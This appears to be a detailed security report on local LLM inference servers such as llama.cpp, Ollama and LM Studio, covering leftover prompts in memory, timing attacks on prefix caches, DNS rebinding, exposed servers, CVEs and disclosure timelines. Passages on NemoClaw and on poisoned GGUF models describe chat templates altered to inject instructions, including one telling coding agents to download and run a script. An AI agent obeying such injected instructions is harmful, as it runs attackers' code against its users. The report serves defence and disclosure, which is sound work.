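Running part of the model on a GPU did not remove the copies from ordinary memory. With a 9-billion-weight model split this way, the researchers found nine marker matches there after one request and 16 after two more. In a separate measurement, the nine matches were still there after ten idle seconds. This is unsurprising, because the server prepares the text on the CPU even when the GPU does the arithmetic. However, the researchers did not test a model running entirely on a GPU.

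After they stopped the server, they found no matches in the memory it had used. A flaw in the server therefore can't expose the old copies after a restart. Traces may remain elsewhere on the machine, since operating systems sometimes move memory to swap files on disk to free up space. Murtuza recommends that investigators search those files for prompts that no program has logged.

### Why the copies remain

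Ibrahim and colleagues traced the copies with a debugger and found two causes of duplication. One is how C++ text buffers grow. When a buffer is full, the program requests a larger block, copies the text into it and releases the old one, which still contains the text. For example, if a buffer starts with room for 1,000 characters and doubles each time, a 3,000-character prompt added piece by piece ends up in a 4,000-character buffer and leaves behind two old buffers, one holding the prompt's first 1,000 characters and the other its first 2,000.

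The other cause is temporary objects. Each step in preparing a prompt for the model makes its own copy, which lasts a fraction of a second.

The copies last because the C library's memory allocator keeps released blocks on lists for quick reuse without clearing them. Old text stays until a later request receives the same block and writes over it. This is normal behaviour in C and C++ programs, not a bug in llama.cpp, but it is unusually harmful in a program that handles many people's private text.

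Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a repair has to follow the prompt through every stage of processing, and that clearing the allocator's memory would not be enough. This is only partly convincing. An allocator that overwrote every block on release would erase all the abandoned buffers and temporary objects, and would miss only the copies that the server still holds on purpose. The standard Linux allocator has a debugging option that overwrites released memory. The researchers list it among their configurations but publish a comparison of only the original server and their own patch, so its effect remains unknown.

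### Clearing memory after use

The patch cleared selected request and reply buffers and the KV cache. Ibrahim and colleagues then repeated the test with twelve users.

| | Original server | Patched server |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose prompts were recoverable | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Copies | 110 | 78 |
| Size of the matching memory regions | 10.8 MB | 3.35 MB |

The patch reduced the number of copies by 29% and the volume by 69%, but just as many users were exposed. One surviving copy is enough to reveal a prompt and any password in it, and the remaining 78 copies average about seven per exposed user. The patch might lower the chance that a short out-of-bounds read reaches a copy, but the researchers did not test this.

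Clearing the KV cache changed the average time per request by less than 0.6% for each of four models, measured across 50 requests per model. The changes ranged from −0.016 to +0.019 seconds, and the negative value is measurement noise. All 56 cache cells inspected after release were clear.

Clearing the KV cache adds little overhead, but it probably isn't what reduced the number of copies. The cache contains vectors, so a search for a text marker wouldn't find a prompt there. The drop from 110 to 78 must have come mainly from clearing text buffers. The study doesn't report the overhead of that step separately, but it is likely to be small too, since a prompt usually takes up a few kilobytes and a cache many megabytes. Finding every buffer is harder. Ibrahim and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers but don't mention a llama.cpp release that includes the patch.

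### Prompts stored as tokens and vectors

Searching for readable text also misses other forms of the same prompt, such as tokens. Anyone with the model's vocabulary, which is public for open models, can convert tokens back into text.

In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues studied phone apps that run a model on the device and erase their logs when a user deletes a conversation. Oygenblik (2026) reports in *ORISA Accepted to IEEE SP 2026* that they could recover deleted conversations from batches of tokens still in memory. Ibrahim and colleagues counted only exact matches of the text, which would miss copies held as tokens, so the 110 copies they found are a minimum.

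The KV cache can also reveal a prompt. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that someone who has the cache can reconstruct the prompt, even from a single layer, because each entry corresponds to one input token. Flaws that expose GPU memory or saved caches could therefore leak prompts. An attacker would need a fairly complete piece of the cache and would have to know which model produced it, so a few vectors from a misassigned block are much less useful to an attacker than a few lines of leaked text.

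### Restoring another user's saved conversation

The most reliable disclosure that Ibrahim and colleagues demonstrated relied on a missing access check, not a memory error. llama.cpp's server checks that a client has a valid API key before restoring a conversation's saved KV cache, but it doesn't check whether that client saved the conversation.

The researchers set up two clients with different valid keys. The first saved a conversation containing a secret marker, and the second asked the server to restore it. This worked in all 200 trials, 50 for each of four models.

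A restored conversation is still a set of vectors, so the second client then asked the model to continue it. The model revealed the secret in 126 of the 200 trials:

| Model | Secret revealed |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1 of 50 |

Phi-4's low figure doesn't show that the model's users are safe. The second client had the conversation in every trial, and a single attempt to continue it is a weak test of what a persistent attacker could extract.

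An attacker needs only an API key to exploit this flaw, whereas the two memory errors in the same feature require write access to the folder of saved conversations. Bounds checks and memory-safe languages would not prevent it, because the server reads exactly the file that the client requested.

The feature is off by default, and a server with one user holds no other user's data to steal. The researchers also controlled both clients, so they knew which saved conversation to ask for. They give no CVE number or fixed build and mention no attacks. Operators with several users should treat the flaw as unpatched and keep the feature off by leaving `slot_save_path` unset.

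### Prompts in log files and histories

Desktop programs may write prompts to disk during normal use. Ibrahim and colleagues found their markers in a plain-text LM Studio log days after the requests had finished. The `logSensitiveData` setting was on in the installation they tested. After they turned it off and restarted the program, no new markers appeared in the files they examined.

That setting may not cover everything. Murtuza examined an older version of LM Studio and found complete conversations in JSON files, copies of uploaded documents that can remain after the user deletes the chat, and a history of every request, including those from scripts. The program also had a folder for login keys, which may include tokens for services such as Hugging Face.

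Ibrahim and colleagues found no prompts in Ollama's files, while Murtuza found a plain-text history of them. The findings probably differ because the history file records only what a user types into Ollama's own command-line program, not requests from other software. Ollama's server log can also contain full prompts if the operator turns on debugging.

Anyone who can read these files gets complete conversations in order, with dates in LM Studio's case, whereas an out-of-bounds read gives fragments. On a personal computer, the files are probably the easier target, but a remote client of a model server normally can't access them.

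### Guessing prompts from response times

An attacker can time responses to test whether a guessed text is in the prefix cache. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains how to extend the guess token by token, keeping each addition that produces a fast answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the time to the first token of the reply for 50 cached and 50 uncached prompts on each of four models. The averages ranged from 20 to 318 milliseconds for cached prompts and from 786 to 2,998 milliseconds for uncached ones. The cached and uncached times did not overlap for any model, even over an internet connection with a round trip of 78 milliseconds.

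They also simulated less regular connections by adding random delays. Their measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that a random uncached request takes longer than a random cached one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for pure guessing. If the added delays follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and outweigh the other variation,

AUC ≈ Φ(gap / (σ × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the gap is the difference between the two average times. The AUC stayed at 1.000 up to a σ of 100 milliseconds. At 1,500 milliseconds it was 0.90 for Phi-4 and between 0.63 and 0.68 for the other models.

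The model names appear to be mixed up in these results. The study's table lists a gap of 945 milliseconds for Phi-4, for which the formula gives an AUC of 0.67. Gemma's gap of 2,680 milliseconds gives 0.90, the value reported for Phi-4. The slowest times probably belong to Phi-4, the largest of the four models. A mix-up would not affect the conclusion that ordinary network delays fail to hide the difference.

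Pennas and colleagues ran vLLM with models of different sizes and found that the timing gap grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. With a model of half a billion weights, they could hardly see a difference. The gap shrinks on faster GPUs and almost disappears when many requests arrive at once, because waiting in the queue then takes longer than the computation saved.

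The attacker also has to guess the prompt's contents. A cached prefix matches only from its first token, so to test a name in the middle of a prompt, the attacker must already know everything before it. This is realistic when many prompts follow a template and differ in one field, but much harder for a freely written letter.

Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector on three collections of conversations, and it flagged personal information in 19% to 27% of prompts. The highest figure comes from UltraChat, whose conversations are AI-generated. With the personal details hidden, a language model could fill them in from the rest of the prompt in 23% to 53% of the flagged prompts. This test measured only how guessable the details are and involved no timing, but an attacker could use response times to check the guesses.

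Hiding the times is not always enough, because the order in which a server handles requests may also reveal a match. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes one such attack, PromptPeek, on servers that prioritize requests with the longest cached prefix.

Giving each user a separate cache stops both kinds of leak between users, but the server must then process common text again for each user. Two proposals try to avoid this repeated work. Pennas and colleagues built a system that detects suspicious sharing of prefixes between users and isolates only those prefixes. It reused up to 70% more cached data than full separation and cut response times by up to 30%. *Mirage* (2026) keeps sensitive prefixes in the shared cache and disguises response times once it detects probing. Both depend on recognising an attack from its pattern of requests, so separate caches are safer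 for medical or legal prompts.

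## How attackers reach a model server

To steal prompts or keys from a model server's memory, an attacker has to send the server a request or get someone to load a malicious file. Who can send requests depends mainly on the network address where the server listens.

### Listening addresses

A computer has a separate address on each network it is connected to, plus 127.0.0.1, which always means the computer itself. A server program can listen for connections on any or all of these addresses. It also uses a port, a number that distinguishes it from other programs on the same machine. If it listens only on 127.0.0.1, also called localhost or the loopback address, only programs on the same computer can connect. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0, which stands for all of the computer's addresses, accepts connections from every network the computer is on.

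According to Ollama's *FAQ*, the program listens on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, unless the operator sets a different address in the `OLLAMA_HOST` variable. Many operators change the address to 0.0.0.0, according to the CVE record at GCVE, which gives the same default address. Cyera's claim that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default conflicts with both sources.

Cyera may have been thinking of Docker, which runs a program in a container with its own private network. A program that listened only on 127.0.0.1 inside a container would be unreachable from outside it, so Ollama's Docker image presumably listens on 0.0.0.0. The operator then "publishes" the port, which connects it to a port on the host computer. The command in Ollama's *Docker* guide publishes port 11434 without specifying a host address. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that this opens the port on all of the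 host's addresses and calls the behaviour insecure by default. Putting 127.0.0.1 before the port number limits access to the host itself.

Cyera's statement is therefore wrong about an ordinary installation but about right for someone who copies the Docker command. Docker describes its published ports as incompatible with ufw, a common firewall tool on Ubuntu and Debian, so even if that person blocks port 11434 with a ufw rule, the rule may have no effect.

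### Port forwarding, tunnels and the missing login

A home router normally blocks incoming connections from the internet, so setting `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0 on a home computer exposes Ollama only to the home network. Port forwarding, a router setting that passes connections on one port to a chosen device, removes this protection.

A tunnel gets around the router without changing its settings. A program on the computer makes an outgoing connection to a company such as ngrok or Cloudflare, which assigns a public web address and sends visitors' requests back through the connection. Ollama's FAQ gives commands for both. The requests reach Ollama from a program on the same machine, so a server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 can still be open to the internet. The commands also relabel each request as addressed to localhost, so it passes a check that Ollama applies to requests from outside.

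| Setup | Other devices on the network | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary installation (127.0.0.1) | No | No |
| 0.0.0.0 behind a home router | Yes | Only with port forwarding |
| 0.0.0.0 on a rented server with a public address | Yes | Yes, unless a firewall blocks it |
| 127.0.0.1 with a tunnel | Through the tunnel's public address | Yes |

The documented Docker command has the same effect as 0.0.0.0 in this table.

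Ollama's local interface has no login, and none of these setups adds one. Anyone who can connect can list, run, download, copy or create models, according to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). The attack on Ollama's quantizer, CVE-2026-7482, needs only functions like these.

### Strangers on the internet and devices on the same network

An attacker can find a model server on the internet without knowing who runs it. Scanning programs can try port 11434 on a huge number of addresses, and search engines such as Shodan publish lists of the servers that respond. The attacker may learn whose server it is only from the data it leaks.

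On an office or home network, an attack could come from a guest's device, a laptop with malware or a badly secured smart device. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) points out that any such device can use an Ollama server that listens on 0.0.0.0. If the server runs in a Docker container, other containers on the same Docker network can connect to its ports even if the operator has published none. In Docker releases before 28.0.0, machines on the same network switch as the host could also reach ports that the operator had published only to 127.0.0.1.

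For companies, the office network is probably the more serious exposure. A shared assistant has to accept connections from employees' computers, so it can't use the safe default. Its memory also holds many people's prompts. llama.cpp's RPC server has the same problem.

### Other programs on the same computer

Listening on 127.0.0.1 doesn't restrict which programs or users on the computer can connect. On macOS and Windows, Ollama starts when the user logs in, so the port is usually open.

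On Linux, the standard installer sets Ollama up to run under its own user account, and the operating system stops other ordinary accounts from reading Ollama's memory. But a program running under one of those accounts could still send Ollama the requests that trigger CVE-2026-7482 and receive part of that memory. The flaw therefore matters even on a server with the default address, especially on a shared machine such as a university's GPU server. It matters less on a personal computer, where malware that already runs as the user has easier ways to steal data.

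Browser extensions have less access. According to the FAQ, the user must allow an extension through the `OLLAMA_ORIGINS` setting before it can use Ollama. The FAQ's sample setting allows every extension in Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Someone who copies it to get one extension working gives all the others the same access.

### Web pages and DNS rebinding

A web page can run scripts in the browser on a visitor's computer. Browsers therefore enforce the same-origin policy, which normally stops a script from reading replies from other sites. The browser identifies a site by its name and port, not by the IP address behind the name.

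DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, lets the owner of a name change its address at any time. DNS rebinding exploits this:

1. The user opens a page on the attacker's site. The browser looks up the site's name, gets the address of the attacker's server and loads the page.
2. The attacker changes the DNS entry so that the same name now leads to 127.0.0.1, or to the user's address on the local network.
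3. A script on the page sends another request to the same name. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the model server on the user's own computer.
4. The name and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the reply as coming from the attacker's site and lets the script read it.

Ollama checks requests from web pages in two ways. It compares the site that sent the request with the site the request is addressed to, but DNS rebinding passes this check because both are the attacker's site. It also requires the request to be addressed to a local name such as localhost, which stops rebinding because the browser still puts the attacker's site name on the request. Ollama versions before 0.1.29 were vulnerable to rebinding, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-28224* (2024), which lists no exploitation of the flaw.

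However, Ollama skips the check for local names when it listens on any address other than loopback, probably because people on a network may use many names for the same server. As a result, an operator who sets `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0 so that other devices on a home network can connect may also expose the server to web pages, even if the router blocks every incoming connection.

### CVE-2026-65105 in NVIDIA NemoClaw

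NemoClaw is an NVIDIA tool that runs an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to protect the rest of the computer. The agent can use a model that Ollama runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox is a Docker container, which can't reach Ollama at the host's 127.0.0.1, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0. But during installation it displayed a message that Ollama was on localhost, so few users would have had reason to check.

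Oasis Security found that this configuration let a web page take full control of Ollama through DNS rebinding. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that the flaw is in the setup where Ollama runs on a Windows host.

Itach and Luz used the access to change the model's chat template, which formats each conversation, so that it added an instruction to every system prompt. The agent's own system prompt would have replaced one stored with the model, but the agent does not control the template, so the instruction stayed in effect in later conversations. The model's name and size looked the same as before.

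The web page could use every Ollama function, including creating and pushing models, without exploiting a memory error. If the computer had a version older than 0.17.1, a page could plausibly have exploited the quantization flaw too, although Itach and Luz did not try this.

*NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports that NemoClaw 0.0.106, released on 10 August 2026, connects to Ollama only if Ollama listens on loopback. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* gives the NemoClaw flaw a severity score of 8.1 and found no reports of real attacks when Oasis disclosed it on 25 August. NVIDIA's fix does not protect users who set Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0 themselves.

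Browsers have begun to add a defence. Since late 2025, Chrome has asked for permission before a page from the public internet connects to the local network or to the computer itself. Chrome bases the prompt on the address it is about to contact, so changing what a domain name points to shouldn't avoid it. A previously silent attack would then need the user to click "allow". Some users will, particularly if they also use legitimate websites that connect to local models. The prompt also has no effect on attackers who don't go through a browser. Itach and Luz don't name the browser in their demonstration or mention a prompt, so their work is little help in judging how well this defence works.

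### How many servers are open to the internet

Counts of Ollama servers on the public internet range from under 8,000 to about 300,000. The highest count is from Cyera in May 2026, and Cyera does not explain how it counted them. The Hacker News repeated that figure as the number of servers the quantization flaw probably affects.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different hosts over 293 days, though far fewer were online at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. More than half of the hosts were on telecom networks, including those of home internet providers. Home providers often give customers new addresses, so one home computer may count as several hosts.

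Counts from shorter periods are lower. Ibrahim and colleagues took a passive snapshot on 4 July 2026 and found 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports one researcher's scan from April. Cornelißen describes a Rapid7 scan of 10 November that found 7,675.

| Count | Period | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
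| Cyera | May 2026, method not given | About 300,000 |
| SentinelLABS, all hosts | 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS, persistent hosts | 293 days | About 23,000 |
| AI Productivity | April 2026 | About 25,000 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 4 July 2026 | 32,723 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

Most of these figures suggest that tens of thousands of Ollama servers are open at a given moment. Cyera's number could be a total over a long period, but Cyera gives no method, so readers can't check this. Rapid7's low figure might mean that operators have closed many servers since July, or only that Rapid7 counted more strictly.

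Comparing different scans can easily produce a false trend. AI Productivity reports a 22-fold increase, from 1,139 servers in September 2025 to about 25,000 in April 2026, but the earlier number comes from a different scan, by Cisco Talos. SentinelLABS's data covers March to December and already includes about 23,000 persistent hosts, so most of the apparent growth probably comes from the change of method. Any count also includes some honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to record attacks.

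### Why a reachable server may not be vulnerable

A server that answers on port 11434 may run a version of Ollama that fixes the quantization flaw. Neither Cyera nor The Hacker News estimates how many of the 300,000 servers ran an older version. Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, but the user has to restart it to apply them. On Linux, the operator has to run the installation script again to update, so outdated copies are probably more common there.

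What an attacker can do also depends on how the server and its network are set up. A proxy may let strangers chat with a model but block the functions that create and push models. If the network blocks outgoing connections to unknown registries, leaked memory would stay in a file on the server. Many flaws in other programs need a particular feature, such as a video model in vLLM or a folder for saved conversations in llama.cpp.

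SentinelLABS also warns about how similar the servers are. It found that 72% of the quantizations it observed used 4-bit formats, and that 48% of hosts had one such format, Q4_K_M. A flaw in the code that handles a popular format could affect many servers at once. But the shared software is probably a bigger concern than the shared format, because all these servers run Ollama and an attacker who can upload a model can choose whatever format the flaw requires.

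Attackers can abuse an open server even without a memory error. Nearly half the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model request actions from other software. Attackers can also use a server to generate text at the owner's expense.

### Malicious model files

A malicious model file can reach a server that accepts no connections from other machines. The attacker publishes the file on a public hub, and the victim downloads and opens it. This is the most natural route for the GGUF parser flaws in llama.cpp and the bad group indices in GPTQModel.

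Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. They contained a remote access trojan for Windows, which lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. The trojan sat after the last tensor, in a part of the file that model loaders never read. On 26 November, an update from the account changed the chat templates so that each model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. The user still had to copy and run the command.

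The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands might obey it.

Neither account involved a memory error. The trojan was harmless to the loader, and the usual bounds test would not have detected it because that test allows extra bytes after the last tensor. The safetensors loader is stricter and rejects any file whose tensors don't fill it exactly.

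The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong because, as the article notes, Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person may download a file several times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives 1,946 downloads for the two Mir2k models and reports that copies from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the template that triggers it. Most of those downloads were therefore probably harmless unless the user later updated the file. All five models were still online on 27 November.

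Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but Düzgün's tool looks only for suspicious templates and hidden bytes. A file with a false tensor size or a bad group index need not contain either, so the result is weak evidence that no such files are on Hugging Face.

An attacker can combine the two routes by telling an open Ollama server to download a model from a registry the attacker controls. The server's operator doesn't have to choose or open anything.

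### Evidence of real attacks

Attackers are interested in model servers. The security company GreyNoise ran Ollama honeypots that recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, including two separate campaigns.

One campaign used server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into making connections for the attacker. One of its methods was to abuse Ollama's function for downloading models. According to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*, the campaign relied on a service built for security testing, so some of the activity may have come from researchers or bug bounty hunters. The other campaign looked for misconfigured proxies that might give free access to commercial models. SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign* counts 80,469 sessions, 88% of the total, from 28 December to 8 January.

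Rapid7's November scan found signs of access by strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers, or 54.8%. On 3,091 servers, someone had left models with marker names, some of which included the server's own address. This looks like automated labelling of servers that let strangers create models. Cornelißen's table also lists 1,817 servers with models from a bare IP address instead of a named registry. The two groups add up to 4,908, so at least 699 of the 4,209 servers must have had both signs.

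These traces don't show that anyone read the servers' memory. But an attack on the quantization flaw could leave a similar trace, because the attacker has to create a model whose name begins with the address of the registry that will receive it. The names alone don't show whether such a model came from that address or was meant to go there.

Attackers have also exploited other kinds of flaw in Ollama and related software. Torres (2026), in *Exploited vulnerability*, reports that VulnCheck added CVE-2026-103663 to its list of exploited flaws in December 2026, based on public reports of attacks. This path traversal flaw in Ollama's download function lets an attacker use a file path that leads outside the intended folder. Version 0.35.0 fixes it, so upgrading to 0.17.1, which fixes the quantization flaw, is no longer enough. CISA had not added the flaw to its catalogue, and Torres had not confirmed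 the attacks independently. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, describes attacks in August that used a request-forgery flaw in MLflow, a program for managing machine learning models.

No public reports describe real attacks that used the memory errors in Ollama's quantizer, llama.cpp's file parsers and RPC server, vLLM's handling of embeddings and video, GPTQModel, TensorRT or NVIDIA Triton. Some of these flaws have public exploit code, and researchers have attacked Triton at a hacking contest.

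Attackers may have had little need for memory errors, since an open server without a login already lets them run and change models. But the lack of reports is weaker evidence against attacks on the Ollama quantization flaw than against attacks on some others. GreyNoise's study period ended before that flaw became public in February 2026, so its honeypots were unlikely to have recorded copycat attacks. An attack also takes three ordinary requests and need not crash the server, so the theft could easily go unreported unless the operator kept detailed logs or noticed an unfamiliar model.

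## How these flaws are found, reported and patched

Researchers have found memory errors in model servers by reading source code, running automated tests, using AI tools and entering hacking contests. Each method tends to find different kinds of flaw. People who run the software then need both a fix and a CVE record, but for several flaws one or the other came months late or not at all.

### A day of fuzzing the GGUF parser

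Ibrahim and colleagues tested llama.cpp's GGUF parser in two ways. They first altered valid model files according to rules they had chosen, changing fields such as tensor dimensions, offsets, allocation sizes and architecture names. The parser rejected every altered file before the model started.

They also ran AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, for 24 hours. AFL++ starts from valid files, changes them and records which parts of the program each version reaches. It keeps any file that reaches new code and changes it further, so it gradually reaches deeper parts of the parser without a description of the file format. The researchers turned on AddressSanitizer, which reports accesses outside a buffer or to freed memory, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which reports operations whose result the C language leaves undefined. In more than 12 million runs, about 140 per second, neither sanitizer reported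 an error and the parser never crashed.

That is encouraging for a parser with a long history of overflows, but Ibrahim and colleagues rightly limit the result to the files and settings they tested. Integer overflows are especially hard to find this way. CVE-2026-27940, for example, needed tensor sizes that added up to just below 2^64. If the records added afterwards took up 1,000 bytes, only the last 1,000 totals below that limit would wrap. The chance that a random 64-bit total is one of them is

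1,000 / 2^64 ≈ 5 × 10^−17

Twelve million random attempts would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of making the unsigned total wrap. Fuzzers improve the odds by deliberately trying extreme values, but AFL++ has no feedback to guide it closer, because a total just short of wrapping runs the same code as a small one. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer doesn't normally report the wrap, because C defines how unsigned numbers wrap. AddressSanitizer would report an error only if the program then accessed memory outside its buffer.

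### Ten flaws found by reading the code

In August 2026, Vladimir Tokarev and Ofek Itach, researchers at Cyera, presented ten flaws in llama.cpp at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference. They had looked at three ways data or control passes into llama.cpp's C++ code: Java or Kotlin calls from Android apps, web requests to its server, and the numbers in a GGUF header.

To find use-after-free errors, researchers wrote down the steps of normal operation, then imagined two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) going through those steps. They looked for a moment when one thread could free memory the other still needed. If the code seemed to allow this, they built a test. Some suspected errors proved impossible to trigger.

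A use-after-free flaw was found in a llama.cpp server option that unloads an idle model to save memory. A thread handling a request checks that the model is loaded and then prepares the request. If the main thread unloads the model between these two steps, the request thread uses a vocabulary that no longer exists. The flaw has two CVE numbers because requests can reach it in two ways. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) covers six server functions that bypass the usual task queue.

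| CVE | Error | Location | Fix in llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-43622 | Incompatible routines reserve and release memory | Old Android sample | b7446 |
| CVE-2026-70640 | Use-after-free | Android sample | Partial, in b7446 |
| CVE-2026-43627 | Integer overflow | Function that reserves space for a batch of tokens | None known |
| CVE-2026-43628 | Integer underflow and out-of-bounds read | Code that picks the next token | None known |
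| CVE-2026-43629 | Out-of-bounds write | Restoring a saved conversation | None known |
| CVE-2026-43630 | Out-of-bounds read | Restoring a saved conversation | b8487 or earlier |
| CVE-2026-43631 | Use-after-free | Unloading an idle model | None known |
| CVE-2026-43632 | Use-after-free | Unloading an idle model | None known |

Cyera found that five of the ten flaws were unpatched on 1 June 2026 and names four of them. The fifth is probably CVE-2026-43628, because CVE Program's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026) links to Cyera's patch but not to a fix from the project. If so, the three numbers missing from the table (CVE-2026-43623, CVE-2026-43624 and CVE-2026-43626) belong to patched flaws. CVE-2026-70640 is outside the block of numbers that VulnCheck reserved for the ten flaws, so it may replace one of those numbers.

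Operators are safer assuming that the five flaws are still open. Cyera has published patches, but people have to compile llama.cpp themselves to use them, which few users of a desktop program will do. When CISA assessed the records in August, it listed no exploitation of the flaws in the idle-model, batch and token-picking code.

CVE Program's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) gives CVE-2026-43631 a severity score of 9.2 and describes it as remote code execution, but Cyera did not take the attack that far. It got data of its choosing into the released memory about once in 100 attempts. To run code, an attacker would still need to defeat ASLR and keep the server from crashing on the false data. The request also has to arrive in a narrow window as the server goes to sleep, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*. Operators can avoid both flaws by leaving `--sleep-idle-seconds`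 unset. Cyera did demonstrate code execution with the Android flaw, inside an app and with that app's permissions.

The score of 8.5 for CVE-2026-43628 doesn't match its description. The score is based on a local attacker who needs a user's help and on a high impact on confidentiality and integrity. The description is of a flaw that someone without an account can trigger with an ordinary web request, causing a crash and distorted token choices. Under CVSS 3.1, a crash that anyone on the network can cause scores 7.5.

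### How both results can be true

The AFL++ campaign tested only the parser, which contains none of the eight flaws in the table. Saved conversations have their own file format, and the code that picks the next token runs only after a model has loaded. The idle-model flaws require two threads to overlap, but the campaign tested one file at a time. GRIEF varies the timing of requests, and KVGuard detects misuse of cache blocks that ordinary sanitizers miss.

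A file can also pass the parser and cause an error later, as one with a bad group index does in GPTQModel. This is why Keys, in the CanSecWest study, followed values past the loader into compiled code. Fuzzing llama.cpp's parser could not have found the Ollama flaw, which was in a quantizer that Ollama's developers had written themselves.

The parser's version matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues took their internet snapshot in July 2026, months after llama.cpp's maintainers added overflow checks in b8146. If the parser they fuzzed was equally recent, it no longer contained the known overflows. The 2023 parser, which a single bad string length could overflow, would probably have crashed quickly under the same test.

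Reviewers reading code can find errors that depend on timing or unusual features, but they can't measure what they missed, whereas a fuzzer can report how much code it ran. Neither result shows that llama.cpp has no other flaws, and the AFL++ campaign is weak evidence about code outside the parser.

### AI-assisted discovery

The CERT Coordination Center credits Jeremy Brown with finding CVE-2026-5757 in Ollama's quantizer through "AI-assisted vulnerability research". Its note doesn't name the tool, describe how Brown used it or give the number of false leads he discarded.

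Cyera independently found what is very probably the same missing check as Brown, so Brown's finding was probably real. The two reports went to Ollama a week apart, which suggests the flaw was not very hard to find and an attacker could have found it too. It is unclear whether the note's doubtful claim of an out-of-bounds write came from the AI tool, from Brown or from CERT/CC.

In May 2026, Hermes Agent produced six findings about GGUF parsers. None demonstrated a memory error, and the one rated critical concerned a calculation that works correctly on 64-bit systems.

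Seven findings from two sources are far too few to estimate a rate of false reports. Even a larger collection would reveal little about how many bad leads a tool generates, because people publish the results they consider worth publishing. The Hermes post shows that dismissing a weak report can take work, since someone has to read the surrounding code and sometimes check the size of a variable on different systems.

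### Pwn2Own Berlin

The Pwn2Own contest pays researchers to demonstrate previously unknown flaws on stage. In 2025, two teams successfully attacked NVIDIA Triton. Researchers have since described several Triton bugs, including an out-of-bounds write and a command injection.

The 2026 contest had a category for local inference programs. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, lists these successful attacks on the first day, alongside others on browsers, operating systems and coding agents:

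| Target | Purpose | Bugs | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | Runs models on a desktop computer | Five, including request forgery and code injection | $40,000 |
| LiteLLM | Gives programs one interface to many models | Three, including request forgery and code injection | $40,000 |
| Chroma | Database for AI applications | Integer overflow and a race condition | $20,000 |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Converts models between formats | An overly permissive list of allowed items | $20,000 |
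| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | As above | Input that selects which code runs | $10,000 |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | As above | Path traversal | $10,000 |

Only Chroma's bugs are of types that often lead to memory errors. The LM Studio chain shows that an attacker can take over a model program with other kinds of bug, though Childs names only two of the chain's five bugs, and the others could include a memory error. He mentions no attacks outside the contest. He also gives no CVE numbers or fixed versions, so users of these programs should install the newest releases.

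Contestants found 47 new flaws and earned $1,298,250 over the whole contest, according to Childs. The results for the first and third days include no attempt on Ollama or Triton, but contestants choose their own targets, so this doesn't mean the two had become safe.

Contest results probably also undercount memory errors, because an exploit has to work within the allotted time. Three attempts on the first day ran out of time. Code injection usually works the same way every time, while a memory exploit may depend on where the program places its data. An exploit that succeeds once in 100 attempts, like Cyera's first step against llama.cpp's server, would be a poor choice for a contest.

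### From report to CVE record: the Ollama flaw

The Ollama flaw has the best-documented timeline, and it includes both Cyera's report and Brown's.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 9 February | CERT/CC notifies Ollama of Brown's finding |
| 24 February | An Ollama developer commits the fix |
| 25 February | Ollama acknowledges Cyera's report and shares the fix; Cyera confirms that it works |
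| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE for a CVE number |
| 22 April | CERT/CC publishes Brown's finding and writes that no patch is available |
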